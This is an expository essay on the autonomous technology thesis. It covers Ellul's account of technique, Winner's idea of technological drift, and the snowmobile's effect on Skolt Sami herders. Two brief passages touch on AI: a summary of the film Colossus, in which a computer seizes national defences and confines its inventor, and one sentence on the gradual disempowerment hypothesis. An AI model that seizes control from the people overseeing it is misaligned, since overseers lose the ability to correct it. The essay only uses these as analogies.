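# The autonomous technology thesis and loss of control without a controller

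## What it means to lose control of technology to no one

The autonomous technology thesis is the claim that technology is in some real sense outside human control and follows a course that no one sets. It belongs to political theory and the philosophy of technology, and its classic statements date from the decades after the Second World War, when writers were thinking of weapons programmes, motorways, assembly lines and government departments. According to the thesis, people lose the ability to direct something they have built, and nobody else gains it. This differs from most complaints about power, which name somebody who has too much of it.

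The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954) gave the thesis its most uncompromising form in *The Technological Society*. He used the word "technique" for all rational, efficiency-seeking methods in every field, of which machines are only a part. In the foreword to the 1964 English translation, the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote that technique produces its effects without a plan, and that "no one wills it or arranges that it be so".

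The American political theorist Langdon Winner started from Ellul in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but he treated the idea of runaway technology as something to examine, asking which experiences lay behind it and how much of it was true. He admitted that the idea looks "patently bizarre" on the surface. He wrote that a reasonable answer to whether he believed it himself had to consider the claims grouped under the name "autonomous technology" one at a time.

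### The definition

Winner describes the idea as the belief that people no longer control technology and that it "follows its own course, independent of human direction". The theories he collects all hold that the desired and rational ends of human beings do not control technology, and that "technology in a real sense now governs its own course, speed, and destination". The first claim is easy enough to understand, but the second is harder because governing is normally something agents do.

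Winner explains the thesis using Immanuel Kant's distinction between autonomy and heteronomy. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives to itself, and heteronomous when external laws, namely the deterministic laws of nature, govern it. Calling technology autonomous then means that it is not heteronomous, so no external law governs it. For technology, Winner says, the external law would be human will. The thesis is therefore that human will does not govern technology, and a person can hold it without believing that technology makes laws for itself.

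Ellul went further, writing that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner calls this a one-for-one exchange. Ellul's claim does not follow from the definition alone, since a person may have no say over the electricity grid and still direct much of the rest of their life. He needs a separate argument that technique reaches into everything.

Ellul concedes in *The Technological System*, a later book, that no technology, however autonomous, can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context. A railway, for example, needs capital, law and passengers. The dispute is over whether anyone's purposes steer the technology that develops under those conditions. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, also list technological autonomy and technological determinism as two separate theses in Ellul. Roughly, autonomy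 concerns what steers technology and determinism concerns how far technology shapes society, so a society could in principle lose control of a technology that changed it very little.

The word "technology" causes trouble of its own. Winner observes that it once meant the practical arts and had come by the twentieth century to cover almost anything, so he divides the ground:

- *Apparatus* is the physical devices: tools, machines, weapons, appliances.
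- *Technique*, which Winner uses more narrowly than Ellul does, is the skills, methods, procedures and routines that people follow.
- *Organization* is technical social arrangements such as factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams.
- A *network* is a large-scale system that combines people and apparatus across great distances.

The thesis is implausible for a single tool, such as a hammer, but worth taking seriously for large technical systems, such as a power grid or an air force, in which thousands of people each handle a small part.

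### The tool-use picture

The thesis contradicts the ordinary account of how people relate to their tools. As Winner describes that account, a person starts with an end in mind, chooses an instrument, usually after weighing two or more methods, uses it in the established way, and judges the result by the original end. A householder who wants a dry cellar, for example, compares a pump with a drain, installs the pump, and checks the floor after the next storm. The householder is in control because they wanted a dry cellar before they chose the pump and still judge the pump by that aim.

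According to Winner, this view rests on three beliefs: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is neutral, so its benefit or harm depends on how it is used. He doubts all three in the case of advanced technology. Most people understand only a tiny part of the technical systems they depend on, and specialists are no better off outside their own field. Weapons systems and freeways seem to expand by their own momentum. Large systems, which Winner calls "tools without handles", favour certain ends and obstruct others before anyone has decided how to use them.

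The point about knowledge is the weakest of these, because an airline passenger who could not repair the engine can still decide where to fly. Winner has a better argument, which is that large systems divide up the sequence so that few people have access to all of it. Consumers come in at the last stage and enjoy a product whose goals and design they had no part in choosing. Winner calls this "utilization" to distinguish it from use. Operators come in at the middle. Each person may act sensibly, and there may still be nobody who both chose the goal and can make sure the result meets it. The goals may also change to suit the available means, which Winner called reverse adaptation.

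### Machines with wills, and machines left running

The autonomous technology thesis holds that people can lose control of technology even if no machine has a will of its own. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, by contrast, people lose control to somebody, a giant computer that takes over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union and has its inventor locked up. The political theorist George Kateb had such stories in mind when he scoffed at the idea that machines will develop a will of their own and make servants of their makers. His objection is fair to the film but does not apply to the thesis.

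Winner takes the stories as symbols. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live underground and depend for everything on a Machine that seems to be the only living thing left. Winner reads the Machine's apparent life as human activity that people have handed over and no longer recognise as theirs. Ellul's prose can also make technology seem alive, because he habitually writes about technique as if it were a person. Winner defends this habit as a metaphor for how thoroughly people have invested their lives in their methods. The metaphor is misleading unless readers can translate it back into statements about what people do.

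Automation is also distinct from loss of control. Aristotle imagined a shuttle that would weave by itself on command, and remarked that masters would then need no slaves. An automatic pilot similarly corrects deviations from its track with no hand on the controls. But someone set the track and can change it, so an unattended machine may be under perfect control. A technology can also be out of control while people are operating it. Winner compares the technological order to a car and warns against supposing that no one is at the wheel. People want things and make decisions at every stage, but he questions how far the driver's actions determine where the car goes.

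### Another agent, an accident, or no one

Control of a technology can pass to another agent. In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe went to see a chess-playing automaton and correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside. Some critics expect to find people in control behind every story of runaway technology too. Seymour Melman, writing on the American military economy, insisted, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He also argued on practical grounds that citizens can identify and oppose a human decision-maker, whereas talk of a Frankenstein weapons system leaves them with nothing to do.

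People can also lose control of technology through an accident, as when a boiler bursts or brakes fail on a hill. The equipment has stopped working as its builders intended, but nobody has taken it over, and a repair fixes the problem.

The autonomous technology thesis concerns cases where people lose control of a technology even though it works properly and no one else is secretly controlling it. In a hypothetical example, five towns each run a bus, and each town council can set its departure for any minute of the hour. To spare passengers a long wait, one council times its bus to meet the next town's. The others do the same, until the connections form a ring. Each decision is sensible and popular, but afterwards no council can move its bus by more than five minutes without stranding passengers changing from another bus. When a new school opens in one of the towns, its council wants the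 bus to leave half an hour earlier but cannot make the change.

Suppose we measure each council's power by the range of minutes within which it can schedule its own bus. The five councils began with 60 minutes each, or 300 in all, and finished with five each, or 25. They lost 275 minutes, and no one gained them. If a regional company had taken over the timetable, the councils might have lost just as much, but the company's power would have risen. Measuring only relative power would not show the change, because each council held a fifth of the total both before and after. Treating the timetable itself as the winner would explain nothing, because a timetable has no aims. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation, concerns a loss that can take this form.

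### A test

The cases differ in whether the system's course would change if people's aims changed. When a company runs the buses, a change in the company's aims changes how they run. When a bus has broken down, nobody's aims affect where it goes until a mechanic has repaired it. In the ring of five towns, no single council can change the timetable by changing its aims.

If all five councils changed their minds together, however, and had some way of meeting, they could move the whole timetable by half an hour in an evening. So the answer depends on whose aims change and whether those people can act together. In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul says his forecast will fail if enough people become aware of the threat and determine to upset the course of events. He is much less guarded in the last chapter, where he calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical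 world now coming into being. The foreword's version is more defensible. It leaves room for the claim that scattered changes of aim, made by individuals or from inside a single office, do not alter the course, while a concerted change might.

In a passage quoted at length in *Reframing Technocracy*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing, Winner replaces the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" He asks whether technical requirements prevail regardless of the character of the people who ostensibly hold power. The test is whether replacing the ministers and directors would change what happens. If it wouldn't, their privileges are poor evidence that they control technology, and may show only that an elite has, in Winner's phrase, "a comfortable seat for the ride".

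The test is easier to state than to carry out. Satisfaction with a system is not evidence of control over it, since a passenger can be happy with a train's destination without driving the train. People can find out whether they control the system only when their aims change, which may seldom happen if those aims have adjusted to what the system provides.

### Forerunners

Karl Marx had already described the products of human activity consolidating into "an objective power above us, growing out of our control", and Winner credits him with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology. But Marx thought that the capitalist class held this control and that a revolution could take it back. Max Weber described a less personal process, rationalization, in which calculated, goal-oriented procedure spreads through social life. *Technique and Control* places Ellul firmly in Weber's tradition.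 According to Winner, the American writer Lewis Mumford, who called the modern technical order a "megamachine", began with factual studies of technical change and eventually asked what technology had to do with not being free. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book of interviews, Ellul (2004) gives the credit to his friend Bernard Charbonneau, who by 1934 regarded technique as the decisive factor in the modern world.

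Ellul came to think that technique could explain the twentieth century as capital had explained the nineteenth for Marx. He started from what he called an extremely simple idea, that a Soviet factory and an American factory were exactly the same thing. This applies the counterfactual test to whole nations, since the owners, the law and the official creed differ but the factory does not. The comparison is suggestive, but it proves less than Ellul needed. He says in the same interviews that both societies felt a need to increase industry whatever it took, so they shared an aim for their factories even though they disagreed about who should own them. The comparison counts against Marx's view that ownership is decisive, but it doesn't show what a society with some other aim would have built.

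## Ellul's account of technique and why he calls it autonomous

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul defines technique as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency", meaning that nothing more efficient is available at the time. The book has sections on education, vocational guidance, propaganda, amusement, sport and medicine, as well as industry and the state.

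Ellul defines technique by distinguishing technical operations from the technical phenomenon. A technical operation is anything that someone does by a certain method to attain a particular end, such as teaching reading the way they learned it. The technical phenomenon begins when people compare the available methods by their results and keep the most efficient, so that "the multiplicity of means is reduced to one". A ministry that tries four reading methods on similar classes and writes the one with the highest scores per hour into the curriculum has added to technique without using a machine. So has an office manager who times the clerks and redesigns their forms, or an advertiser who prints two versions of a notice and drops the one that draws fewer replies.

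The philosopher Wha-Chul Son calls this narrowing of methods the efficiency principle and treats it as the core of Ellul's theory. Son's chapter appears in *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century* (2013), which Carl Mitcham co-edited. Ellul thought the principle was recent. In the *Perspectives on Our Age* interviews, he said that anyone who studies older techniques is surprised by how little efficiency mattered when people chose them.

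Some of his conclusions follow trivially from so wide a definition. If every deliberately improved method counts as technique, then schools and offices are obviously full of it. His substantive claim is that once people compare methods in this way, the result determines their choice.

### The six characteristics

Ellul first mentions two characteristics of technique, rationality and artificiality, but doesn't discuss them at length because he considers them obvious. He then describes six others in detail. The sociologist George Ritzer, in the same collection, finds it strange that Ellul passes over rationality, since it was Max Weber's great subject and Ellul hardly mentions Weber.

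Automatism means that measurement settles the choice between methods and people only register the result. Ellul compares it to seeing that four is more than three, which is nobody's personal decision. In surgery, for example, he thinks that when a once-impossible operation becomes feasible, people no longer choose or decline it.

Self-augmentation means that technique grows out of its own earlier results, through small contributions from many people and without an overall decision. Aircraft engines improved this way, as thousands of engineers adjusted valves, alloys and fuels. Ellul's first law of this growth is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. His second is that progress tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic, because a discovery in one field can combine with methods in many others.

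The arithmetic behind the second law concerns how many ways existing methods can be combined. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of methods roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of pairs among *n* methods is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows more slowly than a geometric series. If people can combine any number of methods at once, there are about 2ⁿ combinations, and each new method doubles the total. But most combinations are useless and somebody still has to find the good ones, so neither formula gives a rate of progress.

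Ellul uses "unity", or "monism", to mean that all techniques share the same features and that people cannot keep the good uses of a technique while discarding the bad ones. He gives the example of the police, who have to watch everybody, including people who have done nothing, if they want to catch criminals as efficiently as possible.

Linkage is the way one technique makes another necessary. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, which left them short of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom used the surplus. Factories with so much cloth to sell needed new commercial methods, and merchants with distant customers needed better transport.

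Ellul calls technique universal both geographically and qualitatively, meaning that it spreads to every country and into every kind of activity. In *The Technological System* he denies that this makes all countries alike, and he expects folk songs, costumes and marriage rites to flourish. He finds the common element in cases such as "appropriate technology", the movement to give poorer countries simpler equipment suited to local conditions. Its supporters said they had stopped worrying about efficiency, but they still required the equipment to be economical.

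The last characteristic is autonomy. According to Ellul, people fit each technical element to the rest of the technical system before they fit it to a human need or a social order. A dishwasher, for instance, must match the standard width of kitchen cabinets, the voltage of the grid and the pressure in the pipes, regardless of what the household would prefer. He concludes that technology "maps its own route" and is not subject to outside judgment, whether from morality or the state.

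### A system without feedback

In *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977 and in English in 1980, Ellul moves from describing a society full of techniques to describing techniques that form a single system. He borrows an example from Georges Seurat, a French writer on technology transfer. In the old factory, families of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of parts between them, so a breakdown in one workshop did not disturb the others. In the new factory, one very large machine performs each stage, material flows through without a pause, and information from every stage goes to a single control room. A fault at any stage therefore affects the whole factory. Ellul thinks the computer has joined the techniques of an entire society in much the same way. According to the Kirkus review of the book, he also rejects the idea of a ruling technocracy, because each expert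 oversees a limited field and none of them runs the whole.

In the new book, Ellul also claims that this enormous system has no feedback. By his strict definition, a system has feedback only if it checks its results and, when they are bad, changes the process at its origin. If a factory poisons a river, redesigning the factory so that it stops producing the poison would count as feedback, while a purification plant downstream only compensates for the damage. Ellul says that the technological system only ever compensates, and that each compensation is one more thing to keep running. He quotes the British ecologist Edward Goldsmith, who similarly says that people who rely on purification plants for clean rivers are obliged to keep the plants going.

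His main example is housing. Builders put up flats to the most economical technical standards, with disastrous social and psychological results. They kept building the same kind of flats for twenty years because too many decisions and too much equipment depended on the design. He also cites the Concorde airliner and a refuse incinerator at Pau, in south-west France, as projects that people completed even after they knew they were mistakes.

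Ellul sees two obstacles to correcting technology's harmful effects. Many of the worst effects are qualitative, such as the loss of natural rhythms and spontaneity, and instruments do not register them. Even when people know about an effect, someone has to carry that knowledge back to the start of the process, because computers do not connect themselves to the rest of the system. In his view, people in traditional societies continuously learned how they stood with their surroundings through a shared religion and customary law, whereas modern technology runs only on data about itself. He allows that further technique could probably solve unemployment, pollution and population growth, but he thinks dealing with the endless growth of complexity would require going back to the source and reorganising everything.

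The housing example supports Ellul's argument less well than it seems to. In March 1973, four years before his book appeared, the French minister Olivier Guichard issued a circular to stop the building of large housing estates. Builders finished many that they had already started. The change took twenty years, and tenants suffered in the meantime, but the government had gone back to the origin of the process and changed it, which is feedback by Ellul's own definition.

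Ellul would answer that a minister is outside pressure, and that he had said feedback could come only through people. The argument depends on where he draws the edge of the system. He counts engineers as part of the system when they extend a technique. In a footnote, he writes that technicians have absorbed the technological ideology so fully that their judgments are "its direct expression". But when people correct a technique, he treats their involvement as a "nontechnological element" that runs counter to autonomy. If he counted people as part of the system in both cases, it would have feedback whenever somebody noticed the damage and changed the plan. If he excluded them in both, it would have no feedback, but it would not grow either, because nobody would be building anything.

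Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, offers a more consistent boundary. Niklas Luhmann was a German sociologist who described law, the economy and science as self-referential systems, meaning that each responds to its own operations and human beings are part of its surroundings. Lovasz reads technology as such a system, autonomous both from people and from the other systems of society. This reading removes the inconsistency but weakens the conclusion, because Luhmann thought law was self-referential too, and parliaments amend it every year.

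Ellul's remaining claim is that feedback is weak and late, because the people who would have to notice the damage grew up inside the system and have no way to measure much of it. This is plausible, and evidence could settle it, since it is a claim about how often and how quickly people correct their mistakes.

### The argument in steps

Ellul never sets out his case for autonomy as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

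1. People in every field look for the most efficient method.
2. They can measure efficiency, so a comparison of methods leaves them nothing to choose.
3. Each technique creates problems that call for further technique.
4. Moral and political limits give way when they conflict with efficiency.
5. Therefore no one sets the course of technique.

Ellul's premises rule out the ways people might control technique. In his account, engineers cannot choose a method they prefer if measurements favor another. A society cannot stop at its present level of technique, because its existing techniques have left it with problems to solve. If a legislature or a church forbids the next step, the prohibition does not last. Nor can people keep control by choosing the ends that methods serve, because those ends fade from view or change to suit the means, a process that Winner developed as reverse adaptation.

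### Efficient for whom?

Efficiency is a ratio of results to inputs, and it can't be calculated until someone chooses which results and inputs to count. Son quotes the philosopher Stanley Carpenter, who wrote that every calculation of efficiency "involves the drawing of boundaries". People attend to some properties and ignore the rest, and once a boundary becomes customary they forget that someone drew it.

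American slavery is an extreme case. *Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, argued that slave plantations had been efficient, and a furious dispute followed. The calculation compared a plantation's output with the land, labour and capital that went into it. It did not count the harm slavery did to the slaves as an input, and including that harm gives a different answer.

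The first premise is therefore true only in a loose sense. People do look for efficient methods, but a method is efficient for some purpose, and people's purposes differ. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of *Technique and Control*, is more careful than Ellul usually is. It describes technique as a rational method for attaining "organizational goals", which means that firms, ministries and armies supply the ends. A cheaper way to process complaints may be efficient for an insurance company but waste a customer's afternoon. On this reading, organisations do set a direction, at least locally, and the puzzle is why their choices add up to a result that none of them chose.

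Son gives an example of people who put the end first. Energy planners normally forecast how much energy a country will demand and then work out how to supply it. In 1982 John Robinson proposed "backcasting", in which planners decide how much energy the country ought to use at some future date and then work back to the policies that would achieve it. Planners can look for efficient methods either way, but in backcasting they choose the amount of energy instead of taking it as given. Ellul would probably expect the target to drift towards whatever the energy industry found convenient. That may sometimes happen, but the definition of efficiency does not make it inevitable.

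### Does measurement leave one best method?

The comparison with four and three works because each is a single number. Methods usually differ in several respects, and a pair of scores such as (4, 2) is neither greater nor smaller than (3, 5) until someone decides how much weight to give each score.

Even a comparison purely in money can favour either option, depending on the period it covers. Suppose a flat in a tower costs 80,000 to build and 3,000 a year to maintain, while a terraced house costs 100,000 to build and 2,000 a year to maintain. Over ten years the flat is cheaper, at 110,000 against 120,000. Over thirty years the house is cheaper, at 160,000 against 170,000. Even with exact figures, the city still has to decide how far ahead to look, whether the tenants' loneliness counts, and if so, how much.

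Ellul's idea of automatism fairly well describes cases where one method is at least as good as its rivals in every respect and better in some. No hospital, for example, debates whether to go back to surgery without anaesthetics. Such cases may be common within narrow engineering problems where a client has already fixed the specification, but they are much rarer among the larger choices that interest Ellul, such as how to house a population or supply it with electricity.

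Ellul himself supplies evidence against automatism. In 1975 the French scientist Lattès argued in *Le Monde* that well-informed citizens could decide France's energy policy, and listed seven questions they would need to answer. Ellul thought this absurd. Energy was one of dozens of such issues, and the greatest scientists contradicted one another on nuclear power, so a citizen who learned more would be less able to decide. This is a serious objection to Lattès, but it also counts against automatism, because the scientists would have agreed if measurement had left one best method.

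Historians who favour the social construction of technology make a related criticism, arguing that a design often wins because of who wanted it and people call it efficient afterwards. Son quotes the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's summary: "efficiency does not explain success; success explains efficiency". In the same collection Mitcham, who is sympathetic to Ellul, admits that Ellul's argument has "waned if not withered" in academic work under attacks of this kind.

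Son tries to rescue the principle by reinterpreting it. He argues that people in a technological society justify everything *in the name of* efficiency, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A smartphone is efficient if we count being able to read e-mail anywhere, but perhaps not if we include the hours spent installing applications and chatting. By choosing what to include, people can call either a nuclear power station or a regional solar scheme efficient. Son thinks this vagueness strengthens Ellul's position, because an empty word that justifies anything gives people no way to object.

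The reinterpretation answers the historians, but it gives up automatism in the strict sense. If people can describe both the nuclear station and the solar scheme as efficient, then efficiency did not determine the choice between them, and whoever made that choice had some control. What remains is a claim about which reasons people will listen to. For example, residents who oppose a motorway because they love the valley may find that the inquiry takes notice only when they talk about property prices and journey times. Jennifer Karns Alexander's history *The Mantra of Efficiency* (2008), which Son cites in support, traces the word from waterwheels into law, education and biology. This is good evidence that people appeal to efficiency very widely, but it cannot show that the appeal always succeeds.

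Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society* that no one can foresee all the consequences of a technical action. Son uses this against reformers who want engineers to include social and environmental harms in their calculations. He says engineers cannot complete such a calculation because the long-term effects are unpredictable. But the engineers Ellul describes could not complete theirs either. Somebody decided when to stop calculating, and the method the engineers registered as best was the best according to that unfinished calculation.

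### Problems that call for more technique

The third premise, "A technical problem demands a technical solution", is the most convincing of the four. Ellul says he met this principle again and again, and it describes a real habit. *The Technological System* reports an argument by the American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who noticed that efforts to improve people's behaviour were slow and uncertain and proposed converting social problems into engineering problems wherever possible. For Ellul there was "no finer example" of technology's autonomy. The example is weaker than he thinks, because Weinberg was trying to persuade readers who were free to disagree, and he would have had little reason to do so if the conversion happened by itself.

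Abandoned techniques are a harder test of Ellul's first law of self-augmentation, that technical progress is irreversible. In the passage Ellul quotes, Goldsmith wrote that people who start using the insecticide DDT against malaria have to keep using it year after year. But the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without replacing it with another supersonic aircraft. Individual techniques are therefore reversible, and the law is false if it applies to each of them.

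But most American farmers who gave up DDT switched to other insecticides, and passengers who could no longer fly on Concorde took ordinary jets. The law is more accurate when applied to whole fields of activity. People can give up a particular pesticide far more easily than pesticides in general, because farm sizes and food prices have come to depend on having some way to kill insects. Even for a whole field, this dependence makes going back harder but not impossible.

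### Moral and political limits

Ellul's evidence that morality gives way to technique mostly concerns attitudes. In 1961 the French education ministry surveyed students at the elite scientific schools and those preparing to enter them. Almost all saw no value in philosophy, and they thought studying French was useful for writing reports. Ellul takes this as a sign that technicians regard ethics as a private matter with no bearing on their work. It may be, but students' low opinion of philosophy does not show what they will refuse to build later in their careers. Ellul concedes in a footnote that some scientists have begun to ask moral questions since 1968.

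He also quotes Leonid Sedov, who headed a Soviet commission on interplanetary research and declared that no force could halt the exploration of space. By the time Ellul's book appeared, nobody had been to the Moon for five years, because the American government had cut the Apollo programme short to save money. Space research continued with satellites and probes, but politicians had changed its course, which Ellul says they cannot do.

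Ellul argues that political decisions originate with technicians, though he does not deny that governments intervene or that a military-industrial complex exists. In Soviet planning, for example, experts first established what was possible and useful, and politicians decided within those limits. He adds that a state is an organisation for exercising power and will always choose the technique that increases that power. When politicians do decide on purely political grounds, he says, the result is generally disastrous.

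Ellul's examples of disaster include choosing oil over coal for heating, oil over dams for electricity, and a type of nuclear reactor. He also notes that most of the electronic weapons used in Vietnam had existed for years before the Nixon administration gave them a leading role, and that politicians choose from an arsenal of technologies they cannot all use at once. He concedes more here than he seems to notice, because the politicians who picked oil over coal set the course of technology for a generation, even if they chose badly. The British and French governments likewise kept Concorde going for the sake of prestige and a treaty, when a simple comparison of costs would have ended it.

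Ellul is more persuasive when he asks who would control technology. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had hoped to place it under the control of public opinion, and others wanted the state to take charge. Ellul asks whether anyone has ever seen the wise and disinterested state that these proposals assume. Real states consist of ambitious people working through increasingly technical offices, and a government competent to direct technology would have to recruit the technicians it was meant to restrain. "Let the government decide" is therefore only the beginning of an answer, though this does not prove that control is impossible. Rivalry between states and between firms, which Ellul treats only in passing, may be a better explanation than efficiency for why limits on technology so often fail.

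### The one-for-one exchange

Ellul also claims that human autonomy disappears to the same extent, which depends on technique being universal. If technique fills every part of life, people who have no say over it have no say over any part of their lives.

The case of type 1 diabetes shows that people's control over their own lives, their independence and their control over the course of medicine are separate quantities, and that a gain in one need not equal a loss in another. Before 1922 people with the disease had no insulin, and most died within a few years of falling ill. With insulin they gain decades in which to work, marry, travel and change their minds, but they depend for the rest of their lives on factories, laboratories and refrigerated lorries over which they have no influence. Their control over their own lives has risen and their independence has fallen, while their control over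 the course of medicine has stayed close to nothing.

Ellul answers that the choices technique adds are poor ones. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thinks people are left with the either-or choices that computers recognise. In his example, a woman can decide whether to have an abortion, but she faces the decision as a purely technical one, without its moral content. This is plainly wrong about how people think about abortion, since few decisions provoke more moral argument. His view is more plausible for consumer goods, where, he says, the technological system has determined both the need and the product that meets it. The exchange he describes happens in only some parts of life.

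### Ellul's replies

The most common complaint against Ellul is that he leaves people out. Ritzer says Ellul reifies technique, meaning that he treats it as a thing apart from the people who make it. Ritzer points to website users who invent their own uses for the sites, often at odds with what the owners intended.

Ellul anticipated the complaint in *The Technological System*, where he explains that he is "not personifying in any way" when he writes that technology judges or refuses. He means it as shorthand for what technicians do at every level. He also denies that technique could advance without human desires. People want comfort, money, knowledge and promotion, and by pursuing them they add to technique whether or not they think about it. Inventive users fit this account quite well, because a website's owners can study what users devise and build it into the next version. Ritzer himself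 expects owners to codify and control such inventions.

Ellul answers the charge of fatalism in the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*. He writes that he is describing collective tendencies and does not deny individual action or an inner sphere of freedom, but finds that they make no visible difference at the level of a whole society. The tendencies would become inevitable, he says, if people gave up their responsibility for values and aimed only at adapting successfully. The gloom of his books has a practical purpose in the sense that, as he wrote near the end of his career in *The Technological Bluff*, "we show our freedom by recognizing our nonfreedom".

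Ellul has in mind the kind of regularity seen in road deaths. An insurer can predict next year's total fairly closely even though any driver may decide to be careful, and one driver's care barely changes the total. This regularity is compatible with every driver having free will, and the total can still change. Road deaths in France peaked at more than 16,000 in 1972. The government imposed speed limits and compulsory seat belts the following year, and annual deaths have since fallen to about a fifth of that figure, even with many more cars on the road.

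## Technological drift: outcomes that nobody chose

Ellul described regular tendencies in whole societies. Winner thought most technological change was less regular, so he doubted that "determinism" was the right word for it. He saw "a variety of currents of innovation moving in a number of directions" towards uncertain destinations, and proposed to call this technological drift. In such drift, people choose many innovations separately, each for a narrow reason, and the innovations then affect one another in ways that no person or institution foresaw.

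A determinist may predict a specific outcome, such as that the power loom leads to the factory, whereas Winner predicts only that a society's members will not have chosen the outcome. He quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technological determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which technical change had sped up while the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. This view is more hopeful than Ellul's, because agencies can improve.

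People do make choices in this process. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and his engineers chose their design. But when a tanker breaks up on the shoals and oil covers a beach, the causes include decades of other decisions about cars, refineries and shipping law. Winner asks whether it makes sense to say that "we" chose all this, and answers that "we do not remember having been consulted". His complaint covers both ordinary power, since Onassis made a choice that bound other people, and drift, since the decisions of thousands of people added up to something that none of them had decided.

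### Snowmobiles in Lapland

Winner's fullest example comes from the Skolt Sami, a reindeer-herding people who lost their home territory when Finland ceded it to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Many resettled around Sevettijärvi, in the far north-east of Finland. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto did fieldwork there in 1958 and 1959, before snowmobiles reached the region, and again in 1967, when the herders were using them. He also compared reindeer ownership in 1958 and 1971. Because this is a before-and-after study of one community, the effects of the snowmobile are hard to separate from those of other changes in the same years.

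Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, describe how fast snowmobiles spread in Utsjoki, the neighbouring parish. The first snowmobiles reached northern Finland at the end of 1961. Late in 1962 four young, wealthy and influential herders in the Kaldoaivi district bought snowmobiles, and others copied them. By 1964 snowmobiles were in general use among the district's herders, and within four years the herders had given up the reindeer sled. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by sled, a seventy-year-old, eventually bought a snowmobile too.

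The snowmobile gave the herders the speed they wanted. Before it, men spent weeks at a time in the backlands with their animals and could hold only one or two main roundups a season. In the 1968–69 season, herders used about 40 snowmobiles to gather 5,110 reindeer for six main roundups, and the owners sold 1,750 of the animals. Eight to ten drivers could search a district of 2,000 square kilometres and sleep at home every night.

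But once nobody stayed with the herds in winter, tame reindeer went wild. According to Winner, people could then round them up only with groups of snowmobiles. Müller-Wille and Pelto report that a snowmobile cost $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, and that poorer herders had to find the money or leave herding. Many families around Sevettijärvi sold animals to pay for a snowmobile and its upkeep, and eventually had too few left to continue. Everett Rogers, who retold the study in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, says the average household had 52 reindeer before the snowmobile and 12 in 1971. Some people who left herding took wage work, and others became unemployed, although the traditional community had had no unemployment. Successful herders bought washing machines, telephones and chain saws. Winner concludes that a highly egalitarian society became unequal "almost overnight".

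He uses the case to distinguish choices from adaptive responses. The four men who bought snowmobiles in 1962 made a choice, because they could have kept using sleds and lost nothing, whereas the seventy-year-old was adapting to what others had already done. If we counted only purchases, we would find that every herder had freely bought a snowmobile and miss that the early purchases had removed the alternative for everyone else.

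Later research complicates the story. Helle and Jaakkola (2008), in *Transitions in herd management of semi-domesticated reindeer in northern Finland*, interviewed elderly herders in six districts. In the three southern ones, herders had stopped keeping close watch on their animals by the Second World War at the latest, long before snowmobiles arrived. In the north the change did come with the snowmobile in the 1960s, but in the same decade most districts in northernmost Lapland put up fences, which gave herders less reason to follow their animals. Helle and Jaakkola also say that the official reindeer counts of the 1960s were too low, because herders did not find all the animals and, in the first snowmobile years, could not always drive the confused ones as far as the corral. Some of the reindeer that seemed to have vanished may therefore have been alive in the forest, though owners could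 not sell animals they could not catch. Weather also caused losses, with several hundred animals starving in Kaldoaivi in the spring of 1968.

The inequality lasted. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, reports that all the Skolts at Sevettijärvi lived partly from reindeer in 1951, but only a quarter did in 2002. Of the 41 households still herding in 2002, 18 had fewer than 80 reindeer and two had more than 400. But Itkonen names two causes, mechanisation and the concentration of ownership, and the Finnish state deliberately encouraged the second. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began paying subsidies only to owners of at least 80 reindeer. Shortly after the policy began, 85 per cent of the Sevettijärvi herders objected to it. That part of the outcome was not drift, because officials intended it and the people it affected could see it happening.

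Snowmobiles also have different effects in different places. According to Stammler (2009), Pelto's term for these events, the "snowmobile revolution", became a standard phrase in writing about the region. But Nakada (2021) surveyed four groups of forest reindeer herders in Sakha, in Russia, and warns that snowmobiles have not necessarily changed life so drastically wherever they have arrived. Even in Finland, Skolts in the forested districts south of Utsjoki found it practical to combine snowmobiles with skis and dogs. This variety is evidence against determinism. It is compatible with drift, since Winner never claimed that a machine must have one particular effect, but it means the snowmobile alone does not explain what happened at Sevettijärvi.

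### Too late to object

Winner uses the idea of drift to criticise pluralism, the theory that American politics works through competition between interest groups. The theory goes back to James Madison, and the political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl developed it in the twentieth century. In this theory, people notice what affects their welfare, organise with others in the same position, and bargain with rival groups over laws and money. The theory assumes that people know when something threatens them. In the winter of 1962, the Lapland herders whom the snowmobile would later ruin had not organised against it, and they probably admired the new machine.

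Winner argues that the change has often taken hold by the time such a group can form. The losers can still ask for compensation or a share of the benefits, but it is too late for them to influence the change itself. He calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", after the habit of shutting the barn door once the horses have gone.

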